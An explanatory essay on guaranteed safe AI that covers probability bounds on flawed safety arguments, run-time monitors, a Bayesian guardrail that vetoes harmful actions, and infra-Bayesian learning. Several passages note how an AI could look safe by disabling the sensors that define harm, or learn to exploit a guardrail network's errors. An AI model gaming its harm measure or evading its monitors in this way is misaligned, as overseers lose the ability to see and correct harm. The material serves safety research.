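P(X) = P(X | A) × P(A) + P(X | not A) × P(not A)

A report that puts the probability of a catastrophe at one in a billion has estimated only P(X | A), the probability of the catastrophe if the report's argument is sound. Suppose the report has a 1 in 1,000 chance of containing a serious flaw, and the catastrophe has a 1 in 1,000 chance of happening if the report is flawed. The overall probability is then just over one in a million, about a thousand times the report's figure.

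The same formula applies to a safety proof. Suppose the proof limits the probability of harm to one in a million, and the world model has a 1% chance of being unsound. If we know nothing about the unsound case, harm could be certain in it, so the overall bound is just over 1%. The contamination formula gives the same result. Strengthening the proof to one in a billion would barely change this bound. To meet a 0.5% limit, somebody would have to show that harm is at most about 50% likely if the model is unsound, and to meet a limit of 1 in 10,000, that it is less than 1% likely. The (1 − ε)ⁿ correction makes a similar allowance at each step.

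A 1% chance of a flaw may not be too pessimistic. Ord and colleagues cite an estimate that journals would retract between 0.1% and 1% of papers if all papers received as much scrutiny as those in top journals. They also cite a check of papers in *Nature* and the *British Medical Journal* that found errors in about 11% of statistical results. Most such errors would not overturn a paper, but many serious flaws never lead to a retraction.

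Ord and colleagues divide soundness into three parts: the background theory, the model derived from it and the calculations. A proof checker makes errors in the calculations very unlikely but has no effect on the other two. The designers of the 1954 Castle Bravo nuclear test expected an explosion of 4–8 megatons and got 15. They understood the theory, but their model neglected the contribution of lithium-7, which supplied most of the energy.

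Particle physics has examples of both the problem and a good response to it. The RHIC collider in New York ran for five years on a safety argument that relied partly on the Earth's survival so far. Max Tegmark and Nick Bostrom then pointed out that this reasoning was flawed because people could only observe a planet that had survived. Their corrected estimate of the risk was still tiny, so a flawed argument can have a true conclusion. For the later Large Hadron Collider, *Judicial Review of Uncertain Risks in Scientific Research* (2017) reports that the physicist Michelangelo Mangano spoke of a probability of disaster below 10⁻⁴⁰. The physics behind such a figure is far more likely than that to contain an error.

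Mangano's written case with Steven Giddings was stronger because it did not depend on a single argument. They argued first that any black holes would quickly evaporate. They then argued that if black holes did not evaporate and could grow fast enough to threaten the Earth, those created by cosmic rays would already have destroyed white dwarfs and neutron stars. Ord and colleagues recommend such independent arguments because each covers part of the case in which another fails.

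They also answer the objection that a flaw could just as easily mean the true risk is lower. This is correct for a moderate estimate, but an estimate near zero has almost no room to fall. Their own argument could also be flawed, but even if there is a 90% chance that we should take the report's one in a billion at face value, the remaining 10% raises the average to about one in ten million.

P(X | not A) is the hardest number to estimate, and Ord and colleagues admit that we have little idea of it for the collider. Engineers can sometimes estimate it better. If tests that don't rely on the world model show that harm is at most 1% likely even when the model is unsound, the overall bound in the example falls from just over 1% to about 1 in 10,000. But the tests must not share the model's mistake. For example, if drivers later become more aggressive around autonomous cars, both the model and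 the road tests could be out of date.

### Ways to allow for what the model leaves out

Marc Kennedy and Tony O'Hagan proposed in 2001 that analysts should estimate a model's error along with its parameters. In simplified form:

observation = model(x, θ) + δ(x) + measurement error

Here x stands for the conditions, θ for the model's adjustable parameters, and δ, the discrepancy term, for the model's own error. The analyst usually assumes that δ changes smoothly with x. Suppose a braking model predicts stopping distances of 20 metres at 60 km/h and 35 metres at 80 km/h, but the car takes 22 and 38. The discrepancies are 2 and 3 metres, so the analyst would expect a discrepancy of about 2.5 metres at 70 km/h.

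That is reasonable on the same dry road, but on ice the car might need well over 100 metres. If x doesn't include the road surface, the discrepancy term can't account for this difference. The analyst also may not be able to tell from the data whether a poor fit comes from δ or from the wrong θ, which matters when using θ under new conditions.

A catch-all hypothesis reserves some probability for "none of the above". The analyst with two accident rates could have given 1% to a third hypothesis, that the rate is something else, with every rate from 0 to 100% equally likely. This hypothesis would have a probability of 35% after ten accidents in 1,000 trials, and 99.9% after 20 in 2,000. The data can shift the analyst away from the two original rates because the third hypothesis is specific enough to give every possible result a probability. The hypothesis "something we haven't thought of" isn't,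 so Bayes' theorem can't raise or lower its probability. If the analyst reserves 1% for it and knows nothing more, the bound is again about 1%. Infra-Bayesian learning, which comes from AI safety research, instead allows hypotheses that describe only part of the world.

For unseen kinds of events, there is an estimate that needs no description of them. I. J. Good published it in 1953 and credited the idea to Alan Turing. If n observations include N₁ types that appeared exactly once, then:

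P(the next observation is a new type) ≈ N₁ / n

To see why, we can remove each observation in turn and check whether its type appears among the others. It will be missing only if that type appeared once. If a fleet's 1,000 incident reports include 12 types that appeared once, about 1.2% of further incidents should be of a new type.

This estimate assumes that future incidents come from the same source as past ones. That assumption fails when changed conditions create new dangers or when attackers look for methods nobody has seen. The estimate also doesn't measure how harmful a new type would be. Very small estimates are unreliable too. A type that makes up 1 in 1,000 incidents has a 37% chance of not appearing in 1,000 reports, so even an estimate of zero can't support a claimed probability of one in a million.

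Another defence is a run-time monitor with a simpler backup controller. Ammann's *In response to critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* describes a design in which the verifier only has to show, a couple of steps ahead, that the backup could still bring the system to safety, rather than prove that the main controller is safe indefinitely. The design depends on the sensors revealing a failed assumption in time, and on the backup working in the conditions where the main model failed.

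Suppose a proof assumes that two sensors disagree on at most 1 reading in 1,000, and a monitor raises an alarm after five disagreements within 1,000 readings. If the assumption holds, the chance of a false alarm in a block of 1,000 readings is at most about 0.4%. If rain raises the disagreement rate to 1 in 100, the fifth disagreement comes after about 500 readings on average. At ten readings a second, that takes 50 seconds, and a car travelling at 72 km/h covers a kilometre in that time. If fog blinds both sensors in the same way, they may agree on every reading, so the monitor would not raise an alarm.

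A system that detects a change must also determine what the change means for safe operation. Zou (2026), in *What Today's "World Models" Can and Cannot Tell Us About Safety*, gives the example of a car whose visibility deteriorates.

### Can anyone model the open world well enough?

Critics of guaranteed safe AI believe that these gaps are too large for strong guarantees. Andrew Dickson argued in 2024 that formal models can't capture the physical world accurately enough. In one of his examples, as Ammann recounts it, predicting how dangerous a new virus is would require simulating an entire human body at the molecular level. Dickson therefore doesn't expect provably safe DNA synthesis machines. In the talk *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds (2024) supports formal verification as part of a portfolio but thinks that many papers claim too much for it.

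Martinez Suñe replied to Dickson that a specification can limit the probability of harm instead of requiring a failure rate of zero. This corrects a misunderstanding about what the framework guarantees, but it doesn't answer the objection, because a 1% chance that the model is unsound undermines both a bound of one in a million and a bound of zero.

Dalrymple and colleagues reply that a world model at least makes the assumptions explicit. Ammann adds that a model can be sound without being precise. For example, a model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is sound if the temperature always does. For a virus, a verifier could check whether any of its proteins might let it enter a human cell, and reject the sequence if so. This would also reject some useful gene therapies, but it wouldn't require simulating a body.

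The argument means a model needs less detail, but it doesn't remove the problem. A DNA sequence can also code for a toxin that harms people without any virus entering a cell. The check is sound only if its designers have listed every route to harm, which is the kind of assumption the critics doubt. Ammann accepts that the full biological plan is too hard for current methods, and that the approach suits neither chatbots nor problems that depend on what particular individuals do. Electricity grids and supply chains are better candidates.

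In a comment on Ammann's post, Hatfield-Dodds also called run-time monitoring an excellent idea but said it would be pointless if there really were a guarantee. That would be true of an unconditional guarantee, but monitoring is useful when the guarantee is conditional, because the monitor checks whether the condition holds.

AI can now write formal models quickly, so researchers have begun to measure the quality of those models. Djaffal, Jamal and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating LLM-Generated World Models for Neuro-Symbolic Reasoning*, asked five AI models to turn written descriptions of simple games into formal models. Of 135 attempts, 134 passed the mechanical checks, such as whether probabilities add up to 1, but only 28 exactly matched the reference model. A mismatch isn't always an error, because two reasonable models can divide the same situation differently. In the games, the AI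 models mostly added structure, but in open-ended situations four of the five mostly omitted structure that the researchers expected. Omissions are more dangerous for a safety proof, because a verifier can't check an outcome that the model doesn't contain.

In the survey *Towards Safe World Models*, Yu (2026) argues that predictive accuracy alone can't establish that a world model is safe to use. One reason, according to Zou, is that a model may learn that collisions are more common in poor visibility without representing how the risk changes when visibility worsens.

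The critics are right about very small probabilities in open-ended settings, because nobody can currently show that the chance of the model being unsound is correspondingly small. But there is now some evidence that explicit assumptions are easier to correct, as Dalrymple and colleagues hoped. In *Algebraic World Model*, Pan, Yuan and colleagues (2026) had an AI explore games with unstated rules, write down the rules it inferred, and prove claims about them in the proof-checking language Lean. On two levels with budgets too small to win, it produced valid proofs of impossibility in all six runs, but in two of those runs it overestimated the budget needed to win. One proof put the minimum at 47 when 36 was enough, because the AI had attributed a failed shot to limited range when the terrain had blocked it. That proof would also have wrongly ruled out winning with a budget of 40.

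Pan and colleagues then planted one false rule in an accurate model and asked Claude Opus 5.5 to find a case where the model's prediction was wrong. On one level of the game, it succeeded in 16 of 42 runs when it had the model, the proof and access to the game. When it also had a list of the rules the proof used, it succeeded in 29. Telling it which rule was false raised the number only to 30. The list was therefore almost as useful as knowing which rule was false, at least in a small deterministic game with immediate feedback.

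The AI also repaired both of its faulty models after the researchers told it that a more efficient win existed, which they knew from an exhaustive search of the game. Nobody can do such a search for a system in the open world, so the first evidence of a faulty model may be an accident.

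## How have AI safety researchers built this uncertainty into guarantees?

An AI that learns by acting may cause an accident before it has learned which model of the world is right. Two groups of AI safety researchers have tried to prove useful guarantees about such systems. One group starts from many complete theories of the world and blocks any action that looks too dangerous under a sufficiently plausible theory. The other group's approach, infra-Bayesianism, uses hypotheses that describe only part of the world, so none has to be exactly right.

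### A guardrail made of plausible theories

*Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) introduces its idea with a committee whose members hold different theories of the world. One theory is correct, but nobody knows which. The committee can't underestimate the risk if it uses the highest probability of harm that any member predicts. If it decides by majority instead, it may allow a harmful action because the member with the correct theory is outvoted.

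This is the upper probability of a credal set, and it has the same veto problem, since one absurd theory could block everything. Bengio and colleagues therefore let a theory block an action only if its posterior probability, meaning its probability after the data, is high enough. For each action that the AI proposes, their guardrail does the following:

1. It updates the probability of every theory with Bayes' theorem.
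2. It ranks the theories from most to least probable, and keeps a theory if it has at least a share α of the combined probability of itself and all the theories above it.
3. It calculates the probability of harm under each theory it kept, and rejects the action if the highest figure exceeds the limit.

Suppose the three experts, who put the annual probability of harm at 0.1%, 0.2% and 2%, are equally likely to be right at the start. With α set to 0.33%, the guardrail keeps the third expert's estimate until the system has run for about 270 years without harm. It then drops that estimate, and the bound falls from 2% to 0.2%.

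An analyst could have picked such a cutoff by feel, but this one comes with a theorem. Suppose that one of the theories, i*, really generated the data, and that α is less than δ × P(i*), where P(i*) is that theory's prior probability. Then, with probability at least 1 − δ, the following holds at every moment and for every action:

P(harm | true theory, data) ≤ max over kept theories i of P(harm | theory i, data)

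With a prior of one third and δ = 1%, α must be below 0.333%. So if one of the three experts is right, the guardrail has at most a 1% chance of ever dropping that expert. If the third expert is right, for instance, the chance of 270 years without harm is about 0.4%.

The theorem doesn't require independent data, which matters because an agent's earlier actions affect the data it sees later. Bengio and colleagues prove a simpler result for independent data. With enough data, it is sufficient to check only the theory with the highest product of posterior probability and predicted harm. This second result doesn't establish how much data is enough.

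### Why the guardrail rarely drops the true theory

Let p be the current probability of the true theory, q(z) the probability of the next observation z under that theory, and m(z) the average probability of z under all the theories, weighted by their current probabilities. By Bayes' theorem, observing z changes the true theory's probability to p × q(z) / m(z).

The proof follows the inverse of this probability, W, which is 1/p now and m(z) / (p × q(z)) after the observation. Since observations really do occur with probability q(z), the expected new value of W is:

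Σ q(z) × m(z) / (p × q(z)) = Σ m(z) / p ≤ 1/p

The last step holds because the probabilities m(z) add up to at most 1. So W never rises on average, which makes it a supermartingale. The same is true of a gambler's money in a fair game, and a gambler who can't go into debt has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever multiplying the original stake by 100. Jean Ville proved the general version of this in 1939. Applied to W, it means that the true theory's probability has at most a 1 in 100 chance of ever falling to a hundredth of its prior. If it never falls that far, it stays above α and the guardrail keeps the theory.

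The 1% covers the system's whole lifetime, so it doesn't compound from step to step as ε did in the (1 − ε)ⁿ formula. But the chance of harm still grows with each action. Bengio and colleagues note that 25 actions, each with a 10% probability of harm, have a 93% chance of causing harm at least once.

### What the theorem takes for granted

The most demanding assumption is realizability, which requires the true theory to be on the list and have a positive prior probability. Designers also need to know roughly how large that prior is to set α. If there are a million equally likely theories and δ is 1%, α must be below 1 in 100 million, so a theory that the data have made extremely improbable can still block an action.

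If the true theory is not among those considered, the posterior may never settle. In an example from Bengio and colleagues, a coin is fair, but the analyst considers only two theories, one in which it favours heads and one in which it favours tails by the same amount. The analyst's belief swings between near-certainty in each theory infinitely often.

The theorem also assumes that the system can calculate the posterior probabilities exactly, and that each theory gives a probability of harm. Harm is hard to define in a way that an AI can't exploit. Suppose one theory defines harm as actual injuries and another as injuries that the sensors record. While the sensors work, the two theories make the same predictions, so no amount of data can separate them. An AI could then look safe by disabling the sensors. Bengio and colleagues point out that a guardrail with a small enough α probably keeps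 both theories until the sensors first fail. If the first theory counts tampering as harm, the guardrail can block the first attempt.

### The exploding bandit

Bengio and colleagues tested the guardrail on a bandit, a problem in which an agent repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards. In each episode, the agent could choose among ten actions up to 25 times. The agent could see ten yes-or-no features for each action, and the action's average reward was the number of its "yes" features that were on a hidden list. Individual rewards varied randomly around this average. If a reward exceeded a threshold, the bandit exploded and the episode ended. The most rewarding actions were therefore also the most dangerous, as when a company's profits conflict with safety.

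The agent began by treating all 1,024 possible hidden lists as equally likely. Over 10,000 episodes per setting, the guardrail rejected almost every action when α was close to 0, so the agent rarely died but earned little. Raising α generally increased both reward and deaths, and with α close to 1 the guardrail rejected few actions and the agent often died. At the loosest harm limit, a high enough α made the agent die so early that its reward fell too.

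For intermediate values of α, the guardrail did about as well as a simpler one that averaged the probability of harm over all the theories. Averaging had an advantage because the experimenters drew the hidden list from the same distribution that the agent used as its prior. The experiment therefore doesn't show how well either guardrail works when the prior is bad or a theory is missing.

With 1,024 equally likely theories, the theorem guarantees nothing unless α is below about 0.1%. In practice, at larger values of α, the guardrail overestimated harm more often than the theorem guaranteed, mostly because it overestimated the harm from fairly safe actions. A good overall rate can therefore hide failures on more dangerous actions. When an action had a true 50% probability of causing an explosion, a guardrail with a large α usually underestimated that probability.

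Four of the paper's seven authors, including Yoshua Bengio, list an affiliation with LawZero, a nonprofit Bengio founded in 2025 to develop AI that is safe by design. The paper leaves six problems open, including how to limit overcaution and how to calculate posteriors for realistic theories.

### Hypotheses that describe only part of the world

Vanessa Kosoy and Alexander Appel introduced infra-Bayesianism in 2020 because they thought realizability was hopeless for an AI in the real world. The world contains the AI itself, along with people and other machines at least as complicated, so the AI can't model it exactly. The AI may still be able to learn some regularities, such as how far a car can travel in a second.

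An infra-Bayesian hypothesis describes such a regularity and leaves the rest unspecified. For each action, it gives a credal set over possible outcomes. Appel and Kosoy (2025) use the example of a self-driving car in *Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making*. Physical laws and common habits partly predict how other cars move, but individual drivers have quirks that nobody can assign probabilities to. The hypothesis is true if the drivers' behaviour always stays within the set, even if that behaviour changes from day to day or depends on the car's earlier actions.

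This weakens realizability but doesn't remove it. At least one hypothesis still has to be true in this looser sense, though a loose hypothesis is much easier to get right than a complete theory.

The system finds an action's worst case within each hypothesis, then averages these worst cases using ordinary prior probabilities for the hypotheses. Of the car designs compared earlier, A causes 1 collision in cautious traffic and 15 in aggressive traffic, while C causes 9 in both. If the system gives 90% probability to the hypothesis that traffic is cautious and 10% to the hypothesis that it could be any mixture of cautious and aggressive, A scores 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 15 = 2.4 and C scores 9, so the system chooses A.

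This is less cautious than taking the worst case over everything, which would favour C. It also means an infra-Bayesian system can break a safety limit, as A does in aggressive traffic. Designers who want the limit to hold under every hypothesis have to impose it separately.

### An update that remembers the other branch

Updating each distribution in a credal set by Bayes' theorem can make a system abandon a good plan whatever it observes, as the earlier example of dilation showed. Infra-Bayesianism prevents this by keeping two extra numbers with each distribution. Each member of the set becomes a pair (λμ, b), where μ is a probability distribution over complete histories, λ is a weight and b is a fixed amount of value. Let g be the value of each history, and let L be 1 for histories that fit the new observation and 0 for the others. The update, as Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues (2026) write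 it in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness*, is:

(λμ, b) → (λμL, b + λμ((1 − L)g))

The first part keeps only the histories that are still possible, without scaling their probabilities back up to sum to 1. A distribution that gave the observation a probability of 1% therefore keeps only 1% of its weight. The second part adds the value the system would have expected from the histories now ruled out. A final step rescales the whole set without changing the ranking of the actions.

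In the dilation example, a 0.4% probability of harm might fall entirely under a green warning light or entirely under an amber one. If that harm costs $1 million and shutting down costs $6,000, the best plan is to run the system whatever the light shows, because the expected cost is $4,000.

Now the light shows green. Under ordinary updating, the probability of harm could be as high as 0.8%, for an expected cost of $8,000, so the system shuts down. It would also shut down under amber, so it always pays $6,000, although its original plan would have cost $4,000.

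The infra-Bayesian rule adds the cost that the system would have faced under amber, where it planned to keep running:

| Where the harm occurs | Cost carried forward from amber | Total if it runs now | Total if it shuts down now |
|---|---|---|---|
| All under green | $0 | $4,000 | $3,000 |
| All under amber | $4,000 | $4,000 | $7,000 |
| Worst case | | $4,000 | $7,000 |

Each branch has a probability of one half, so running under green adds half of $8,000 in the first row and nothing in the second. Shutting down adds half of $6,000 in both. The system's original plan to keep running now has a lower worst case than shutting down.

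The rule makes the system's behaviour consistent without making green any safer. The specification has to make clear whether the safety limit applies to the plan as a whole or to each decision, given what the operator knows at the time.

The rule also makes the system's beliefs depend on its goals, because the value g appears in the update. Two systems with the same evidence but different goals would have different sets, so an auditor can't read the set as a plain description of the world. The system also has to work out what it would have gained in situations that never happened. adamShimi (2021) notes in *Infra-Bayesianism Unwrapped* that the theory doesn't solve this problem.

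### What the regret bounds promise

Researchers often measure a learning system by its regret, the reward it loses because it didn't know the truth from the start. Appel and Kosoy compare the system with the best reward that a true hypothesis M could have guaranteed. If V(M) is the highest worst-case reward per round that any action offers under M, then over T rounds:

regret = T × V(M) − expected total reward

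They take the highest value of this regret over every environment that satisfies M. Suppose the best action guarantees a reward of 0.7 per round. If the highest regret is at most 50 over 1,000 rounds, the system averages at least 0.65 per round in any of these environments.

If several hypotheses are true, a system with low regret against all of them does about as well as the most favourable of them allows. A car surrounded only by cautious drivers can therefore benefit from their caution if one of its hypotheses describes cautious drivers. A stricter standard would compare the system with the best action in hindsight, but for some robust Markov decision processes, regret by that standard grows exponentially with episode length.

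Appel and Kosoy's main bound has two sources of regret. One is the decision-estimation coefficient, which measures how much reward the system could lose to hypotheses that its actions don't help it rule out. The other is the error in its predictions. To limit this error, they designed a predictor that works like a betting market. Each hypothesis is a bettor that makes money if the hypothesis is true and the market makes predictions that the hypothesis doesn't allow. An additional, pessimistic bettor makes money if the market overestimates rewards. The total amount of money is fixed, so no bettor can keep winning, which limits the total error. This limit grows only logarithmically with the number of hypotheses. With δ = 1%, it is about 19 for a million hypotheses and 26 for a billion.

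They apply this to a robust Markov decision process whose uncertainty set the system has to learn. Robust value iteration, by contrast, starts from a set that the engineers already know. For episodes of H steps, with S states, A actions and T episodes, the regret grows no faster than the following, apart from logarithmic factors:

H × √(S³ × A × T)

Because the regret grows with the square root of T, a hundred times as many episodes reduce the average regret per episode by a factor of ten, compared with less than five under the best earlier bound. For a different class of problems, called robust linear bandits, the regret now grows in proportion to the number of dimensions of the hypothesis class, rather than the square of that number as in *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* (2024). This bound also depends on the geometry of the credal sets, but not on the number of actions.

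These bounds can take a long time to become useful. With 10 steps, 10 states and 4 actions, the bound on total regret over T episodes is 632 × √T, leaving out constants and logarithms. The rewards are scaled so that the guaranteed value of an episode is at most 1, so the bound is uninformative until about 400,000 episodes. The bound on average regret falls to 0.01 after about 4 billion episodes.

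A bigger problem for safety is that regret is added up over all episodes, so a system can meet the bound and still do badly for thousands of them. The theorem also assumes that the system can start afresh after each episode, so it doesn't cover an accident that ends the experiment for good. The guardrail is designed for such accidents, with a bound that applies from the first action.

### The first implementation

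Aryal and colleagues wrote the first working software for infra-Bayesianism. It handles only finite outcomes and problems without states, in which an action can't change the situation the agent faces next. To keep the calculation manageable, the program stores only the corners of each set. The update moves corners but never creates new ones, so the list doesn't grow. When a set has only one member, the agent should behave like an ordinary Bayesian agent, and the two made identical choices in four test bandit problems.

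The next test was a two-armed bandit that an adversary could control. In each round, the first arm gave a reward of 1 with a probability between 0.3 and 0.7, and the second with a probability between 0.4 and 0.8. The agent knew only these ranges. It always chose the second arm, which guarantees an average reward of at least 0.4 per round, compared with 0.3 for the first. At worst, the second arm's average reward is 0.3 lower than the first's, while the first arm's could be 0.5 lower than the second's.

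The infra-Bayesian agent had a lower worst-case regret than the Bayesian agents in this test, but the comparison favored it. Each Bayesian agent was certain of one extreme combination of probabilities, and some were certain of the wrong one. Aryal and colleagues acknowledge that a Bayesian agent with a uniform prior over the ranges would also choose the second arm. The infra-Bayesian agent also didn't learn anything. It would stay with the second arm even if the first kept giving higher rewards, because an adversary might be trying to trick it into switching.

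A further experiment did involve learning. One arm paid 1 with probability 0.7 and the other with probability 0.3, and the agent had to find out which was which. In "risky" worlds, the better-paying arm also had a small chance of costing 1,000. The infra-Bayesian agent gave no probability to the world being risky, while the Bayesian agents started from a fixed one:

| Worlds that are risky | Agent | Catastrophe rate | Median regret |
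|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | Infra-Bayesian | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 99% | 4% | 9.6 |
| 99% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 65% | 609.6 |
| 1% | Infra-Bayesian | 0% | 39.6 |
| 1% | Bayesian, expects 1% | 1.5% | 0.4 |

The infra-Bayesian agent avoided the disaster that a badly wrong prior caused, but doing so reduced its reward in safe worlds. Its regret of 39.6 there is equivalent to choosing the worse arm 99 times, because the better arm yields 0.4 more per pull.

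A much less extreme prior would have given the same protection. The reported regrets imply that each pull of the trapped arm added 9.6 to regret on average. A Bayesian agent that knows which arm gives more reward should avoid the trapped arm if it puts the chance that the world is risky above about 4%, since 0.04 × 9.6 equals 0.96 × 0.4. Infra-Bayesianism helps most when designers can't defend even a rough estimate of that chance.

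Aryal and colleagues also tested the agent where the world reacts to its policy, as when human drivers learn how an autonomous car tends to behave. They used Newcomb's problem, in which an agent can take either a closed box alone or both the closed box and an open box containing $1. A predictor has put $10 in the closed box only if it predicted that the agent would leave the open one. Taking only the closed box is better on average if the predictor is right more than 55% of the time, and the agent switched to that choice at that threshold. However, it had been told the payoffs and the predictor's accuracy, so it only had to calculate which choice was better.

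### How the two approaches compare

| | Bayesian guardrail | Infra-Bayesian learning |
|---|---|---|
| What must be true | One theory on the list is exactly right, and designers can put a floor under its prior | The world always stays within at least one hypothesis |
| What it guarantees | With probability at least 1 − δ, it never underestimates the harm from an action | Average reward approaches the best that a true hypothesis can guarantee |
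| While the system is learning | The bound applies from the first action | Heavy losses are possible |
| What it must compute | The probability of every theory, then the most pessimistic plausible one for each action | A worst case for each hypothesis; Appel and Kosoy's general method isn't efficient |
| Largest test described here | Ten actions, 1,024 theories | Two actions |

The guardrail's guarantee is more useful for a safety proof than that of infra-Bayesian learning because it limits the harm from the next action, but it depends on a much less believable assumption about the world. Infra-Bayesian learning gives a regret bound, which a developer can't use to support a claim that a system is safe on its first day.

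### Are these methods too cautious?

Bengio and colleagues accept that the guardrail could block far too many actions. Some simple theories fit any amount of data and still predict harm from harmless actions, such as a theory that an action nobody has tried is deadly. Raising α removes such theories but weakens or destroys the guarantee. They suggest using a mentor who demonstrates safe actions, an idea that Michael Cohen and Marcus Hutter developed in 2020. This should work for routine tasks, where a person can show what is safe, but less well for actions that no person has performed.

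The usual objection to infra-Bayesianism is that someone who always plans for the worst would never leave the house. Kosoy and Appel answer that the worst case applies only within each hypothesis, and that hopeless hypotheses don't affect the choice. For example, a meteor that destroys everything whatever the system does lowers every action's score by the same amount. This answer fails for hypotheses in which only some actions lead to bad outcomes. In the trap experiment, the possibility of a trap kept the agent away from the better arm even though almost all the worlds were safe.

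### Can anyone compute them?

The bandit's ten features gave 1,024 theories, few enough for a computer to check one by one. A hundred features would give about 10³⁰, too many to check this way. Bengio and colleagues hope to train neural networks to estimate the posterior probabilities and to search for pessimistic theories, so that most of the computation happens before the system runs. They warn that such a network will make mistakes, which the theorem doesn't cover, and that the AI under supervision might learn to exploit them.

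A longer list of theories also makes the guardrail more cautious. If every theory starts out equally likely, doubling the number of theories halves the prior of the true one, so α has to be halved too. Designers who add theories to make realizability more plausible therefore get a guardrail that is slower and more likely to block an action. A prior that favours some theories would help if the true theory is one of them, but experts can also disagree about which theories to favour.

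The two main questions *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits* left open were whether its method could run efficiently and whether it could extend to problems with states. Appel and Kosoy have since answered the second question, but they don't know whether any polynomial-time algorithm can match the square-root growth of their bound. Vague hypotheses may help with efficiency because they can be much smaller than complete theories. *Fundamentals of Infra-Bayesianism* describes how a system can merge many detailed states into a few, leave the details unspecified, and still have a performance guarantee for the full problem. Aryal and colleagues are working on problems with several steps.

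Bengio and colleagues would also like to use partial theories, similar to the stories people tell about what could go wrong. This might remove the need for one theory that is right about everything. But their proof requires every theory to assign a probability to each observation, which a partial theory doesn't do. Appel and Kosoy's betting market can learn from partial hypotheses, but it limits the total error over many rounds, not the harm from the next action.
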